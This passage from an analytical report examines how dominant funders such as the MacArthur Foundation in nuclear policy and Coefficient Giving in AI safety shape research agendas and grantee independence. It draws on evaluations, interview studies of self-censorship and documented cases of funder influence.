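Gienapp and colleagues worked for ORS Impact, an evaluation firm that MacArthur had hired in 2017 as a "learning partner". They interviewed grantees, government officials and other experts, and surveyed grantees and other nuclear funders. They also read grantees' reports and publications and analysed how members of Congress talked about and voted on nuclear issues. Most of their evidence dates from May 2019 to June 2020. Many of the people who judged the grants' success were grantees themselves, and some findings on American weapons policy rest only on a survey of grantees.

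The evaluators found that grantees had produced a large body of credible research and policy proposals, kept unofficial talks between countries going, and contributed to several decisions. In the United States, these included closing a plutonium facility in South Carolina and funding research on submarine fuel that could not be used in weapons. Grantees also helped find options for Japan's excess plutonium.

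Gienapp and colleagues saw no "line of sight" from the grants to either of the larger goals, a stable system by 2025 and a worldwide agreement after that. The United States had left several treaties and agreements, and a proposed ban on producing weapons material had stalled at the United Nations. The evaluators partly blamed the political climate, but they also found gaps in the strategy's logic, which did not make clear how research papers and informal talks would lead to decisions that only heads of government could make.

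The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges* summarizes the results more favorably, reporting that grantees had a significant impact on reducing nuclear risk, but it reports the same conclusion about the main goal. In *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity*, the foundation says it ended the bet because it could not see a way to reach the goal in time. According to the foundation's description, the evaluation assessed the strategy "as articulated by the program team", so it provides little evidence about the value of the field's other work. When MacArthur, a dominant funder, left because its grants fell short of the target it had set, grantees whose work had nothing to do with that target also lost their funding.

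The second evaluation covers MacArthur's final grants, from 2021 to 2024. The evaluators held 62 interviews over 20 months, 32 with grantees and 30 with outside experts and funders, and compiled lists of publications and events. They rated four groups of grants on a scale of no, some, mixed and good progress.

| Purpose of the grants | Amount | Grantees | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring new people and organisations into the field | $5.5 million | 13 | Mixed |
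| Challenge nuclear deterrence theory | $4.3 million | 5 | Some |
| Reduce the risks of expanding nuclear power for the climate | $3.1 million | 5 | Some |
| Give flexible support to anchor organisations | $12.8 million | 10 | Good |

Half of this money was flexible, the clearest figure available for MacArthur's core support. The good rating for flexible support reflects grantees' efforts to raise replacement funds and their good relations with MacArthur, so it can't be compared with a rating for new research.

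### Did grantees follow the strategy?

The 2020 evaluation shows that grantees did a great deal of work on subjects MacArthur had chosen. It doesn't show that the grants changed what they worked on, since MacArthur may have chosen many grantees because they already worked on uranium and plutonium. The interviews and surveys also began about three and a half years after the board approved the strategy, too late to record what grantees were doing before it. Counting grantees' publications by subject before and after 2015 would be a better test.

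The evidence for the final grants is slightly better. The 13 grantees in the first group had 63 policies and practices to promote diversity and inclusion, 33 of which they had started during the grant period. MacArthur had made diversity a priority, so its money probably helped. But the racial justice protests of 2020 pushed many American organisations in the same direction, and the evaluators name those protests as a key cause.

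Established organisations seem to have changed less. The evaluators found that most anchor organisations still concentrated on arms control and disarmament, while small newer groups worked on climate and diversity. The same people had led the field for decades. Perhaps MacArthur could start new work more easily than redirect old work, as Myers's research on scientists would suggest. The anchor organisations may also not have been asked to change, since their final grants were flexible.

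Deterrence theory, which holds that the threat of nuclear retaliation prevents attack, underlies much of American nuclear policy. MacArthur used its position as a dominant funder to pay for challenges to this orthodoxy, which complicates the usual worry about such funders. The results after two years were modest. Grantees had built a more diverse network of scholars but were still working on the research itself, which suggests that few alternatives were already developed and lacked only funding.

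Security between India and Pakistan is the best candidate for a subject that lost out. MacArthur, the largest funder, chose to withdraw for reasons that had more to do with Washington than with South Asia, though it would be wrong to call this suppression. MacArthur wasn't the only possible source of money. By the foundation's own analysis, at least 17 funders made nuclear grants of $1 million or more a year between 2015 and 2018. ORS Impact left the discontinued grants out of its research, so its evaluation can't show whether the projects found another funder.

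### AI safety grants by subject

*Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, an October 2024 post on the online forum LessWrong, made the much-discussed complaint that Open Philanthropy spent too much on testing AI models and too little on making them safe. Using the funder's list of grants, it found $28 million for technical AI safety research in 2024, of which 68% was for evaluations and benchmarks, which test what models can do and how they behave. The rest went to areas such as interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), robustness and forecasting. Funding for everything except evaluations had fallen by about 80% since 2022.

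The tilt toward evaluations was probably real, but its size is very uncertain. The post came out before the end of 2024, and Coefficient later put its technical safety grants for that year at $46 million, which is $18 million more than the post counted. Evaluations' share for the whole year could have been anywhere from about 41%, if none of that $18 million went to them, to about 80%, if all of it did. Funding for other technical work could have fallen by as little as 40% since 2022. These figures assume that Coefficient and the post's author defined technical research the same way.

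The sorting was also rough. According to *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, the author spent a few hours on it, classified most grants by name alone and expected errors. Names often don't show what general support grants fund. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research General Support* describes a $2.2 million grant to an organisation that works on evaluations, interpretability and governance. That sum equals nearly 8% of the post's 2024 total, so moving a few such grants to another category would change the result noticeably.

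The mix changed quickly afterwards. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* invited proposals in a range of technical areas by April 2025, with a first application of only 300 words. Coefficient's technical grants more than tripled in 2025. If the total in Manifund's table includes both the technical and governance teams' grants, technical research received 38% of Coefficient's money that year and governance about a third. Most of the rest probably went to training, recruitment and general work on catastrophic risks.

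In July 2026 Coefficient, the field's dominant funder, announced its $160 million grant to Resolution, which works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. The grant is more than three times Coefficient's entire technical safety budget for 2024. Another $10 million went to an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. Coefficient's 2024 spending was therefore a poor guide to its interest in alignment two years later.

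A dominant funder can fill a gap faster than a group of smaller ones could, but it can also create one quickly. Because Coefficient supplies most of the money in AI safety, a change in its preferences can shift much of the field's budget. A researcher who trained in interpretability in 2022 and needed a grant in 2024 would have faced a much smaller budget, even though the subject had not become less important.

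Coefficient also influences the agenda through Project Tailwind, which it launched in September 2026. The programme seeks founders for new AI safety organisations and gives them a list of suggested projects. Funding ranges from $200,000 to more than $200 million, and the programme automatically rejects proposals unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. The list may well be good, but organisations founded to carry out a funder's ideas are unlikely to start with very different ones.

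### What the other AI safety funders choose

The smaller funders have noticeably different interests, according to Manifund's profiles.

| Funder | Main interests in AI |
|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Catastrophic risks, through technical research, policy and training |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | Extinction risk, including legal limits on AI development |
| Macroscopic | Misuse, cooperation between AI systems and AI welfare |
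| Schmidt Sciences | Academic research on trustworthy AI |

SFF's priorities largely follow those of its main donor, Jaan Tallinn. He wants to support speed limits on AI development, certification of data centres, liability laws and off-switches, as well as positive uses of AI in areas such as healthcare. In 2026 SFF divided its main round into three tracks, Main, Freedom and Fairness. It expected to give $2–4 million through the Freedom track, but the track ended up with $31.2 million, about half of the round.

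Macroscopic is unusual in supporting work on AI welfare, the study of whether AI systems could have interests that deserve moral concern. Schmidt Sciences mainly funds university researchers. Its 2026 calls for proposals covered trustworthy AI, interpretability, and safety problems that arise when many AI systems interact. Most of its wider AI programme is not about safety, and some of it is meant to make AI more capable.

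These funders make the field more varied than Coefficient's portfolio alone. But SFF, Macroscopic and Schmidt Sciences together gave $75 million in 2025, less than a fifth of what Coefficient gave. A researcher with an idea that only one of them likes competes for a small budget. Coefficient can't easily take up some subjects because Good Ventures declines to fund them.

### When a missing grant matters

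Much of the technical work that seemed neglected in 2024 now has other sources of money. The backers of the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Two American government agencies, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, run AI Forge, which funds university research on interpretability and control with awards of about $1.5 million. If companies and governments will pay for this work, a philanthropic funder has good reason to spend more on independent tests of the companies' models.

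The same sources are much less likely to pay for campaigns to slow AI development or for criticism of a particular company, so a gap in Coefficient's grants for such work would be harder to fill. It is therefore more worrying when a dominant funder overlooks an unpopular policy idea than when it overlooks a branch of computer science, even if the computer science gap looks larger in a database.

Small open competitions give some idea of how many applicants go unfunded. The Corrigibility Research Fund supports research on AI systems that accept correction from people, and its first round awarded $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants. A 2026 round on the platform grantmaking.ai had $1 million for 581 applications. Reviewers endorsed 91 of them and screened out 143, but the money covered only 33, so at least 58 endorsed projects got nothing from that round.

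## What grantees say about independence

Researchers have to ask grantees whether they censor themselves, and people who depend on a funder have good reason to answer carefully. The most revealing interviews come from nuclear policy. In *No such thing as a free donation?*, Egeland and Pelopidas (2022) asked think tank analysts and grant managers how donors influence research, and some answered bluntly. But the donors were mainly arms companies and governments, so the interviews are only indirect evidence about a dominant foundation.

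### Who pays foreign-policy think tanks

Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas started from Campbell Craig and Jan Ruzicka's claim that institutions get money and political support if they defend the existing nuclear order, but not otherwise.

To see who was paying, Egeland and Pelopidas combined the top 40 foreign policy think tanks and the top 40 defence think tanks from a 2017 University of Pennsylvania ranking. Many appeared on both lists, which left 53. They dropped seven that published too little about their donors, and Transparency International because it works on corruption. Most of the remaining 45 are European or American, but others are in China, India, Japan, Russia and South Korea.

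They then searched donor lists and annual reports for two kinds of funder with a stake in nuclear weapons. Companies that build or maintain nuclear weapon systems had given money to 58% of the think tanks. Governments that base their security on nuclear deterrence had given to 91%. According to the article, all 45 had received money from at least one of these two kinds of funder.

The percentages don't quite add up to that. The article also says that 56% had both kinds of funder, so 93% (58% + 91% − 56%), or 42 think tanks, had at least one. Perhaps the other three are among the nine institutes with formal links to a government, which may not list their state funding as donations. The gap is too small to change the conclusion, and the abstract says "effectively all".

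The breadth of the government category matters more. It covers 39 countries, including every member of NATO, so a small grant from the Norwegian foreign ministry counts the same as a large one from the Pentagon. The 91% therefore shows how common such funding is, but not how much any think tank relied on it.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, the top-ranked defence think tank, disclosed between $1.6 million and $3.6 million in donations from 11 nuclear contractors in 2018. The International Institute for Strategic Studies in London disclosed between $0.7 million and $1.1 million from ten. But many think tanks publish only broad ranges or a list of names, so Egeland and Pelopidas could not work out how dependent the grantees in the sample were on their donors. They also couldn't tell whether a donation went to a think tank's nuclear researchers or to another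 department.

In an earlier count, Responsible Statecraft (2021), an online magazine on American foreign policy, reported that major think tanks had received millions from funders with an interest in nuclear weapons, but said it did not know how the money had influenced their work.

### Censorship and self-censorship

Egeland and Pelopidas interviewed 13 people in 2020 and 2021 to identify ways funders could influence research. Nine were current or former analysts at think tanks in the sample. The other four had managed grants for two governments, an arms contractor and a foundation. Some interviewees suggested others, and the group was not meant to be representative. The article describes three ways funders could influence research.

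Censorship is the most direct form of funder influence that grantees described. One senior researcher said they resigned after a director cancelled their project under pressure from its main funder. An analyst's think tank closed after its biggest donor, a government, suddenly withdrew its funding. The analyst was sure that this was punishment for the institute's criticism of nuclear deterrence. A third person said that a funder had guests removed from an event, and a fourth said that managers had told them early in their career to avoid their own speciality because a big funder found it controversial.

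Egeland and Pelopidas call censorship relatively rare. Four of nine analysts reported it, which is a lot, but they were describing whole careers, and people with a grievance may have been more willing to talk. The press gave censorship more prominence than Egeland and Pelopidas did. Responsible Statecraft's *New study reveals rampant conflicts of interest at think tanks* (2023) said that the nuclear industry "works to censor its critics". But in the two most serious cases, the cancelled project and the closed institute, Egeland and Pelopidas identify one donor as a government and don't identify the other.

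Self-censorship was much more common. All but one or two of the analysts admitted to it, and all of them considered it a problem for the field. One said they avoided topics that donors or managers would dislike "all the time". Another said they could discuss the role of capitalism in security only within strict limits, because their think tank wanted corporate donors.

The grant managers' evidence is even more valuable, because they had no reason to make themselves look bad. The contractor's manager hoped grantees would hesitate to contradict the company, and admitted having little interest in their research. A former grant manager at a defence ministry said funding potential critics was a good way to avoid a debate. A third manager, from a foreign ministry, said the ministry's main deterrent was its power to refuse the next grant. Analysts who kept quiet to protect their funding were therefore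 responding to a real risk, at least with these three funders.

Grantees can censor themselves even without a dominant funder. Most think tanks say they don't depend on any one donor, but Egeland and Pelopidas point out that even a small donation can determine whether a report appears or a colleague keeps their job. If so, replacing one large funder with ten smaller ones would not end self-censorship.

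The analysts disagreed about whether more donors help. One thought having several gave researchers more freedom. Another said donors with conflicting interests forced analysts to water down their arguments until nobody could object, and that this was one reason think tanks so often produce nothing new. A third, who worked at an institute with close ties to its main funder, felt fairly free within certain limits, partly because the funder could not easily withdraw the money. The security of the funding may therefore matter as much as the number of donors. A five-year grant from a dominant foundation could leave an institute freer than five one-year grants from different sources.

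### Why perspective filtering ranks highest

Egeland and Pelopidas consider perspective filtering the most important of the three. Suppose 50 analysts defend nuclear deterrence and 50 question it, and funders pay for the work of 40 defenders and five critics. Defenders will then outnumber critics in the debate by eight to one, although nobody has changed their mind or left anything out. All 45 may sincerely believe that their funders have no influence on them.

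Funders only occasionally put pressure on an individual analyst, but they choose whom to support every time they make a grant. Much of a think tank's income comes from contracts for specific reports or events, so its staff spend most of their time on questions that funders want answered. Funders' choices also affect which analysts find jobs, which research groups grow and which institutes survive. Young analysts then learn the subject from the people who were selected. The paper argues that this selection removes criticism of existing policy more than it promotes enthusiasts for nuclear weapons.

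One example comes from archives rather than interviews. According to historical research that Egeland and Pelopidas cite, NATO administrators agreed in the 1980s to stall funding for studies of nuclear winter, the climate catastrophe that some scientists predicted would follow a nuclear war. They also took the topic off the list of subjects worth sponsoring, and neither step required any scientist to change a conclusion.

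But interviews are a poor way to measure filtering. The nine analysts had all worked at leading think tanks, so none of them can speak for people those think tanks never hired. The ranking is therefore a judgement about how funding works, supported by a few accounts. The authors say their evidence shows only that Craig and Ruzicka's claim is plausible.

A stronger test would compare think tanks with and without money from interested funders, but that isn't possible if all 45 received such money. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* might serve as a comparison because it refuses money from nuclear contractors and nuclear-reliant governments, but Egeland and Pelopidas argue that it is affected too, because it takes part in a debate that those funders have shaped. They may be right, but if every organisation in the debate counts as influenced, it is hard to see what evidence could disprove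 the theory.

### From arms companies to foundations

Unlike a contractor that sells missiles, a foundation doesn't lose money if governments disarm. It also usually has less reason to give grants to improve its brand or keep critics quiet. Some foundations do want to promote a particular policy, a motive that grant managers also described.

A funder can refuse the next grant whatever its motives, so grantees may be more cautious with a dominant foundation than with a contractor that pays 3% of the budget, even if the foundation welcomes criticism. The interviews can't test this. Only one grant manager came from a foundation, and Egeland and Pelopidas left funders who favour disarmament to later research, partly because those funders appeared to have comparatively little money.

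A remark in the article about the MacArthur Foundation suggests that a dominant foundation can also protect a field's independence. The article describes MacArthur as one of only two large foundations active in nuclear policy and predicts that its departure would increase the relative influence of arms companies and governments, implying that MacArthur had been offsetting that influence.

The sums make this believable, at least for companies. Around 2018, four of the most prestigious think tanks (the two above plus Brookings and Chatham House) together disclosed receiving between $2.8 million and $5.7 million from nuclear contractors. That money was for all their work, while MacArthur was giving about $15 million a year to nuclear security alone. Contractors also paid many other think tanks, so the comparison is incomplete. MacArthur could not have matched governments, however. The RAND Corporation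 alone received well over $250 million from the US government in 2018, for research on many subjects.

One analyst said that nobody would fund work that questioned nuclear deterrence. MacArthur's final grants paid for such work, so a single foundation could make it possible to study a question that other funders avoided. But groups that turned to MacArthur to avoid contractors' money became dependent on MacArthur instead. Its preferences then mattered most to the people meant to provide the alternative view.

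### What colleagues consider serious

Professional norms, as well as funders, may narrow the debate. Egeland and Pelopidas discuss interviews in which Carina Meyn found that nuclear policy analysts broadly agree on what counts as serious nuclear scholarship. People who stray too far from that consensus risk losing influence. Analysts treat realism, the view that states mainly pursue power and security, as the standard of good work, and a proposal to abolish nuclear weapons can look naive before anyone has examined it.

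If Meyn is right, an analyst with guaranteed funding might still avoid radical ideas to keep the respect of colleagues. The life scientists in Azoulay and colleagues' study, who stayed out of subfields with a famous leader, may have behaved similarly.

Egeland and Pelopidas accept that such norms exist but ask how they became established and why they are so hard to change. Funders may have helped create them over decades by supporting some kinds of scholars but not others. One way to separate the effects of norms from those of money would be to study tenured professors who need no outside grants. If they avoid the same ideas as think tank staff, norms probably matter more than money now, although money could still explain where the norms came from.

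### Climate surveys and who pays for them

Surveys of climate groups have many more respondents than the nuclear interviews, but they reveal less about independence. *Much Alarm, Less Action* (Orensten, Malmgren and Lopez, 2022) surveyed 188 foundation leaders and 120 nonprofit leaders in the United States for the Center for Effective Philanthropy, which studies foundations and collects feedback from their grantees. The response rate was 24% in each group.

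Only 30 of the nonprofits worked on climate change, and just 13 said they did so explicitly. Most of the 30 described their work as environmental projects that also helped the climate. Half of the 30 leaders rated their climate funders' strategies as somewhat effective, but with so few respondents, even a random sample would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. Foundation leaders were hardly more positive about foundations' climate efforts in general, which only 4% called very effective.

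The nonprofit leaders were willing to tell funders what to do differently. They wanted more money for policy and advocacy, more cooperation and more attention to fairness. But this advice was about strategy, and none of the survey's four research questions was about whether grantees felt free to disagree with a funder. The questions covered topics such as how urgent the respondents considered climate change and what they were doing about it.

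The Hewlett Foundation commissioned the study and had several connections to the people involved. Velji (2022) writes in *How Can Philanthropy Rise to Meet the Challenge of the Climate Crisis?* that Hewlett wanted to learn why climate still received only 2% of philanthropic money. Velji directed the Hewlett group that supported the research and sat on an advisory committee of the Center for Effective Philanthropy. The study's own advisory board included people from ClimateWorks and the Climate Leadership Initiative, both of which Hewlett had helped found.

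The Center states that it alone is responsible for the contents, and there is no sign that Hewlett changed any findings. It was also reasonable for Hewlett to pay for an answer to its own question. But the result is a small example of perspective filtering, because someone other than Hewlett would have had to want a study of what climate groups think about their funders' power.

### Why grantees are polite

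The Center for Effective Philanthropy also surveys the grantees of individual foundations. Its *Listening to Grantees* (2004) describes an early round of these surveys, which received nearly 3,200 responses from grantees of 30 large foundations, a response rate of 53%. The Center examined why grantees were more satisfied with some foundations than with others.

In a memo for an Israeli foundation, the Center for Effective Philanthropy (2018) explained that receiving money is pleasant and that grantees overwhelmingly choose the positive half of its seven-point scale. A score of 5.5 can therefore be mediocre, so the Center compares each foundation's scores with those of others.

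The correction works only if grantees inflate their ratings of every funder by the same amount. Suppose two foundations both deserve a 4. Grantees of the smaller one have other options and give it a 5, while grantees of the dominant one can't risk annoying it and give it a 6. The dominant foundation would then look better in the comparison because its grantees are more afraid of it.

A funder can also commission a survey without revealing its name. The Garfield Weston Foundation did this for the survey of British environmental organisations in *Prioritising our Planet* (2020), so that respondents would not adjust their answers to suit the foundation. This is easy and sensible, but it would help less in AI safety, where anyone who received a survey about grants would probably suspect that it came from Coefficient Giving.

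Groups speak more openly about funders in general. Environmental Funders Network's *What does it take to win on environmental issues* reports on 116 British environmental groups, about a quarter of those invited to take part. They complained that grants were short, uncertain and too restricted, and saw no improvement despite years of asking. Low and unstable income made it hard to plan or hire skilled staff. The network's trustees, who represent funders, published these complaints.

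Foundations supplied only 13% of the income in that survey, and the money was spread thinly, so a complaint about funders in general didn't point to any one of them. If one grantmaker supplied 70% of a field's money, the same complaint would obviously be about that grantmaker, and groups might be less willing to make it.

Foundation money matters more to groups that can't raise much from members and donors. Delfin and Tang (2007) found a similar pattern in California foundations' environmental grants from 2000. Grantees that depended more on foundations were younger, had fewer paying members and did not work on local problems or toxic substances.

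By this pattern, AI safety groups should be especially dependent, since most are young and have no paying members. But Delfin and Tang did not show how dependence affects a group's opinions. They listed the effect of foundation money on grantees as a subject for future research.

### AI safety's culture and its anecdotes

Scholars have studied the intellectual culture of AI safety, but there is little systematic evidence about how the field's grantees feel. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, describes an "epistemic community", a group of people who share values and ways of producing knowledge. The community's central ideas come from effective altruism, which tries to find the most useful ways to do good; longtermism, which gives great weight to future generations; and the study of threats to human survival.

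The researchers looked at four activities that hold the community together: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. A student might find the subject through a reading group, get job advice from the same community, and later publish research on its forums. This could make people's views more alike without any funder asking for it.

Ahmed and colleagues say the FTX Future Fund, which gave large sums in 2022, chose organisations, media projects and individuals that expanded the community and its influence on outsiders. This resembles perspective filtering, because the fund gave some people a larger audience without needing to change their opinions.

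The dates suggest that funders did more to enlarge the AI safety community than to create its ideas. Ahmed and colleagues trace the community to the early 2000s, well before Open Philanthropy's first AI grants in 2015, and report that it was still thriving after the Future Fund collapsed. Other funders were still giving, so this doesn't show that the community could have survived without large donors. Ahmed and colleagues studied how the community develops and maintains itself, so their work is better evidence about intellectual diversity than about pressure on grantees.

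Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* also describes a field that built its own intellectual institutions outside universities, and suggests the field may have given up some of academia's strengths. One of those strengths is job security. A tenured professor can criticise a funder and still have a salary next year, but a researcher at a nonprofit that gets most of its money from Coefficient usually can't count on that.

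First-hand accounts of self-censorship are scarce. Lewars describes strategy meetings in which organisations asked what Coefficient Giving would think, but he doesn't name the organisations or say what they worked on. He runs a global health fund and gives examples from several causes, so the meetings may have had nothing to do with AI safety.

The anecdote also has an innocent explanation. Any organisation about to apply for a grant would be foolish not to ask what the funder wants.

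Lewars says Coefficient's grantees worry about relying on it so much. Many want to keep any one funder below half of their income. They may want to protect their independence, but they may also fear a sudden loss of income or expect critics to question their neutrality, which could be true even if they trusted Coefficient completely.

### What a better study would need

The four studies that come closest to asking grantees about their funders differ most in their subject and in who was behind them.

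| Study | Who answered | Who paid for it or ran it | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egeland and Pelopidas | 9 analysts and 4 grant managers | European Research Council | Donors' influence on research |
| Orensten and colleagues | 188 foundation leaders and 120 nonprofit leaders | Hewlett | Attitudes to climate change and efforts to address it |
| Environmental Funders Network | 116 British environmental groups | A network of funders | Income and effectiveness |
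| Garfield Weston Foundation | British environmental groups, mainly larger ones | The foundation, without showing its name | The sector's main challenges |

Donor influence was the main subject of only the smallest study, which a public research council funded. Egeland and Pelopidas, who conducted it, write in *Nuclear Weapons Stakeholders Threaten Independent Analysis* that their programme refuses money from both the nuclear weapons industry and antinuclear activists. This removes an obvious conflict of interest, but it also means they had already decided that such money was a problem. The study does not name its interviewees, and some had left their think tanks, which probably explains why they spoke so freely.

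None of this research shows whether grantees become less independent as one funder's share of their income rises. Delfin and Tang measured dependence but did not study its effects. Egeland and Pelopidas asked about the effects but had too little data to compare think tanks by dependence. They list a funder's share of the budget, the duration of grants and the availability of other money as topics for future work. A study that combined both approaches could ask groups that get 10%, 50% and 90% of their income from one funder whether they had dropped a specific topic in the past year.

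Respondents would need to be able to answer safely. A list experiment could allow this by showing half of them four harmless statements and asking only how many apply to them. The other half would see the same four plus "I have avoided a topic because of a funder". If the averages were 1.9 and 2.3, about 40% of respondents have probably avoided a topic, but nobody could tell which ones. Even with 100 people in each half, the margin of error could easily be more than 25 percentage points, and 200 respondents may be hard to find, since MacArthur's entire nuclear strategy had only 88 grantee organisations.

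In fields this small, long interviews with former grantees may work better. MacArthur's former nuclear grantees can now discuss the foundation without risking their next grant from it, although they may be bitter about losing the money or may not remember clearly what they left unsaid ten years ago.

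## Documented cases of funder influence

Documented cases can sometimes show what a particular funder did to a particular grantee, which interviews with unnamed analysts can't. But cases usually become public because something went wrong and someone leaked a letter, lost a grant or complained, so they show what kinds of influence are possible, not how common they are. Grantees that quietly gave in to a funder, or quietly refused, would rarely appear among them.

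The six cases here involve four mechanisms: direct pressure on a decision, conditions on a grant, refusal to fund a subject, and a funder's financial interest.

### Direct pressure on a decision

The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi) assesses whether large companies are cutting emissions in line with the Paris Agreement. Until 2024 it did not let them meet their targets with carbon credits, which pay for emission cuts elsewhere. On 9 April 2024 its board announced that it would allow credits for "scope 3" emissions, which come from a company's suppliers and customers. The announcement surprised SBTi's staff. In a protest letter made public by Trellis (*Read the leaked protest letter from SBTi staff*), they accused the board of undermining the organisation's governance. An AFP report, *Corporate climate pledge weakened by carbon offsets move* (2024), quotes their fear of "a greenwashing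 platform where decisions are unduly influenced by lobbyists".

Suspicion fell on the Bezos Earth Fund, which had given SBTi $18 million in 2021, according to National Observer (2024). It is unclear what share of SBTi's income this was, though the IKEA Foundation and others also funded it. The Bezos fund had a reason to want the change. Grist's *A climate pledge verifier said it would allow more carbon offsets* explains that the fund was working with partners on a large carbon credit system that needed companies to buy its credits. The partners planned to finish the system's rules less than two weeks after the SBTi announcement. Gilles Dufrasne of Carbon Market Watch, a European nonprofit, called the timing "curious".

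There is better evidence of pressure from the carbon market. BNN Bloomberg's *Inside the controversy that's divided the carbon offsets market* reports, based on people familiar with the event, that leaders of carbon market standards and lobbying groups repeatedly urged two SBTi representatives to relax the rules at an event less than a month before the announcement. The organisers had at first not invited nonprofits that wanted strict rules. BloombergNEF projected that such a change could help annual demand for offsets reach $1.1 trillion in 2050, far more than an $18 million grant, so the industry had a strong reason to lobby SBTi no matter who funded it.

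The Bezos Earth Fund said it did not make decisions for SBTi and was not involved in the board's statement, according to ImpactAlpha's *Science Based Targets Initiative meets realpolitik on the path to Net Zero*.

The complaint about procedure is well supported. NewClimate Institute objects in *The SBTi Board's statement on carbon credits is not grounded in science* (2024) that the board bypassed the staff's ongoing review of the evidence. WWF also says in its *Discussion paper the Science Based Targets initiative Scope 3 requirements* that the board did not follow SBTi's own procedures. Bloomberg reports in *Controversial Call on Carbon Credits Triggers Warning Letter to SBTi* (2024) that SBTi's technical advisers warned it in July of lasting damage to its reputation.

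But none of this shows who persuaded the board, which could have reached its decision without any encouragement from a funder. The policy had other supporters, including the signatories of The Nature Conservancy's *Joint Open Letter on the Use of High-Quality Carbon Credits* (2024), who wanted SBTi to allow limited, temporary use of credits. Only minutes or correspondence could show whether the Bezos fund played a part.

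### Grants with a subject attached

The mildest condition a funder can place on a grant is to specify its subject. In 2015 Iran and six other countries agreed to limit Iran's nuclear activity in return for lighter sanctions. The Ploughshares Fund campaigned for the agreement and paid think tanks and journalists to work on Iran. In May 2016 Ben Rhodes, an adviser to President Obama, said in a New York Times Magazine profile that "we created an echo chamber" and named Ploughshares among the outside groups that had helped.

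iNFOnews' *Group that helped sell Iran nuke deal also funded media*, an Associated Press story from the same month, lists grants from the fund's 2015 annual report. J Street, a liberal Jewish political group, received $576,500 to advocate for the agreement. Three think tanks received smaller sums for nuclear work that included analysis and publicity on Iran: $282,500 for the Arms Control Association, $225,000 for Brookings and $182,500 for the Atlantic Council. National Public Radio (NPR) got $100,000 for national security reporting on themes that included Iran's nuclear programme.

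Ploughshares' 2015 grant to the Arms Control Association was about 18% of the association's budget that year, if the budget was close to the $1.6 million it had in 2021. NPR depended on Ploughshares far less. It had received at least $700,000 since 2005, or around $65,000 a year, which must have been a tiny part of a national broadcaster's income.

The dispute over Ploughshares Fund's media grants was mostly about NPR. Mike Pompeo, then a Republican congressman who opposed the Iran nuclear deal, said that NPR had refused to interview him while a Democratic supporter of the deal appeared regularly. NPR replied that it had no record of his requests, named several prominent Republicans it had featured, and said that it kept funders out of editorial decisions. Ploughshares Fund's *Setting the Record Straight* also denies any influence on coverage. Hudson Institute's *Ploughshares and the Iran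 Deal Echo Chamber* treats the media grants as part of an effort to support the White House.

In a separate statement, Ploughshares Fund said it was proud to have led the Iran strategy group but had funded only about an eighth of the group's members in the previous five years. This is a good answer to the claim that it paid for the whole coalition. It is a weaker answer to the concern about a donor paying for news coverage of a subject on which it has a position. Nonprofit Quarterly (2016) had also raised this concern about grants from the Gates Foundation and David Koch.

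Joseph Cirincione, the president of Ploughshares Fund, discussed the negotiations on NPR at least twice in 2015. NPR told listeners about its funding from Ploughshares only once, which was a clear mistake. In 2020, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said that NPR had received undisclosed money. Ploughshares called this false, and its published annual report did list the grant.

Nobody has identified an NPR story that Ploughshares' money changed. Ploughshares clearly saw journalism as part of its strategy, but it wrote in a strategy document that its earlier funding for reporters at The Nation and Mother Jones, and for a national security desk at the Center for Public Integrity, had not generated enough coverage. The Center's chief executive said it had generally avoided covering the Iran agreement because the subject did not suit investigative reporting.

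Ploughshares was also a small funder. It gave almost $12 million over five years, according to an annual report quoted by the Capital Research Center, a critic of the fund. Its yearly average was about a sixth of MacArthur's for nuclear work. Cirincione claimed that opponents of the agreement had outspent supporters by at least ten to one.

Transformer, a publication that covers AI, depends on its funder much more than NPR did. Its article *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* discusses Coefficient Giving and discloses that Coefficient is Transformer's primary funder. This is better disclosure than NPR's, and the arrangement has attracted far less attention. Public scandals are therefore a poor guide to which grantees depend most on a funder.

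### A grant with a board seat attached

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a young nonprofit laboratory. The grant was for general operating support, which normally lets the grantee decide how to spend the money. But Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, also joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other member would oversee its safety and governance work. He planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and to argue for alignment research, closer study of AI policy, and high-quality basic research.

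Open Philanthropy openly sought influence. It expected most of the benefit to come from its partnership with OpenAI rather than from what OpenAI did with the money. OpenAI had first asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed the larger arrangement in response.

Open Philanthropy did not say what share of OpenAI's income it provided, but said that OpenAI had significant other revenue and that Open Philanthropy was comfortable with the proportion. It added that this was less true of its other AI grantees so far. Open Philanthropy had obtained a formal say over an organisation that probably needed its money less than most of those other grantees did. A funder can gain influence by negotiating a role, as well as through a grantee's dependence on its money.

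OpenAI may also have influenced Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy considered OpenAI one of the two laboratories best placed for such a partnership, largely because of its technical advisers' views. Two of those advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were OpenAI researchers. They shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed all of this and also consulted other laboratories and safety organisations. Still, it is harder for a funder to assess an applicant independently when the funder's advisers work there.

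It is much less clear that the grant changed OpenAI. Open Philanthropy had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI widely, because it might be safer to keep some breakthroughs secure. OpenAI had already published material closer to Open Philanthropy's view by the time the grant was announced, so the board seat can't explain that shift. Open Philanthropy planned to check each year whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to OpenAI's activities, but the announcement came at the start of the grant, too early to report any results.

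### Conditions on public speech

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) supplied only about 6% of the AI safety grants counted for 2025, so its recent decisions are a test of whether a funder must be dominant to have this kind of influence.

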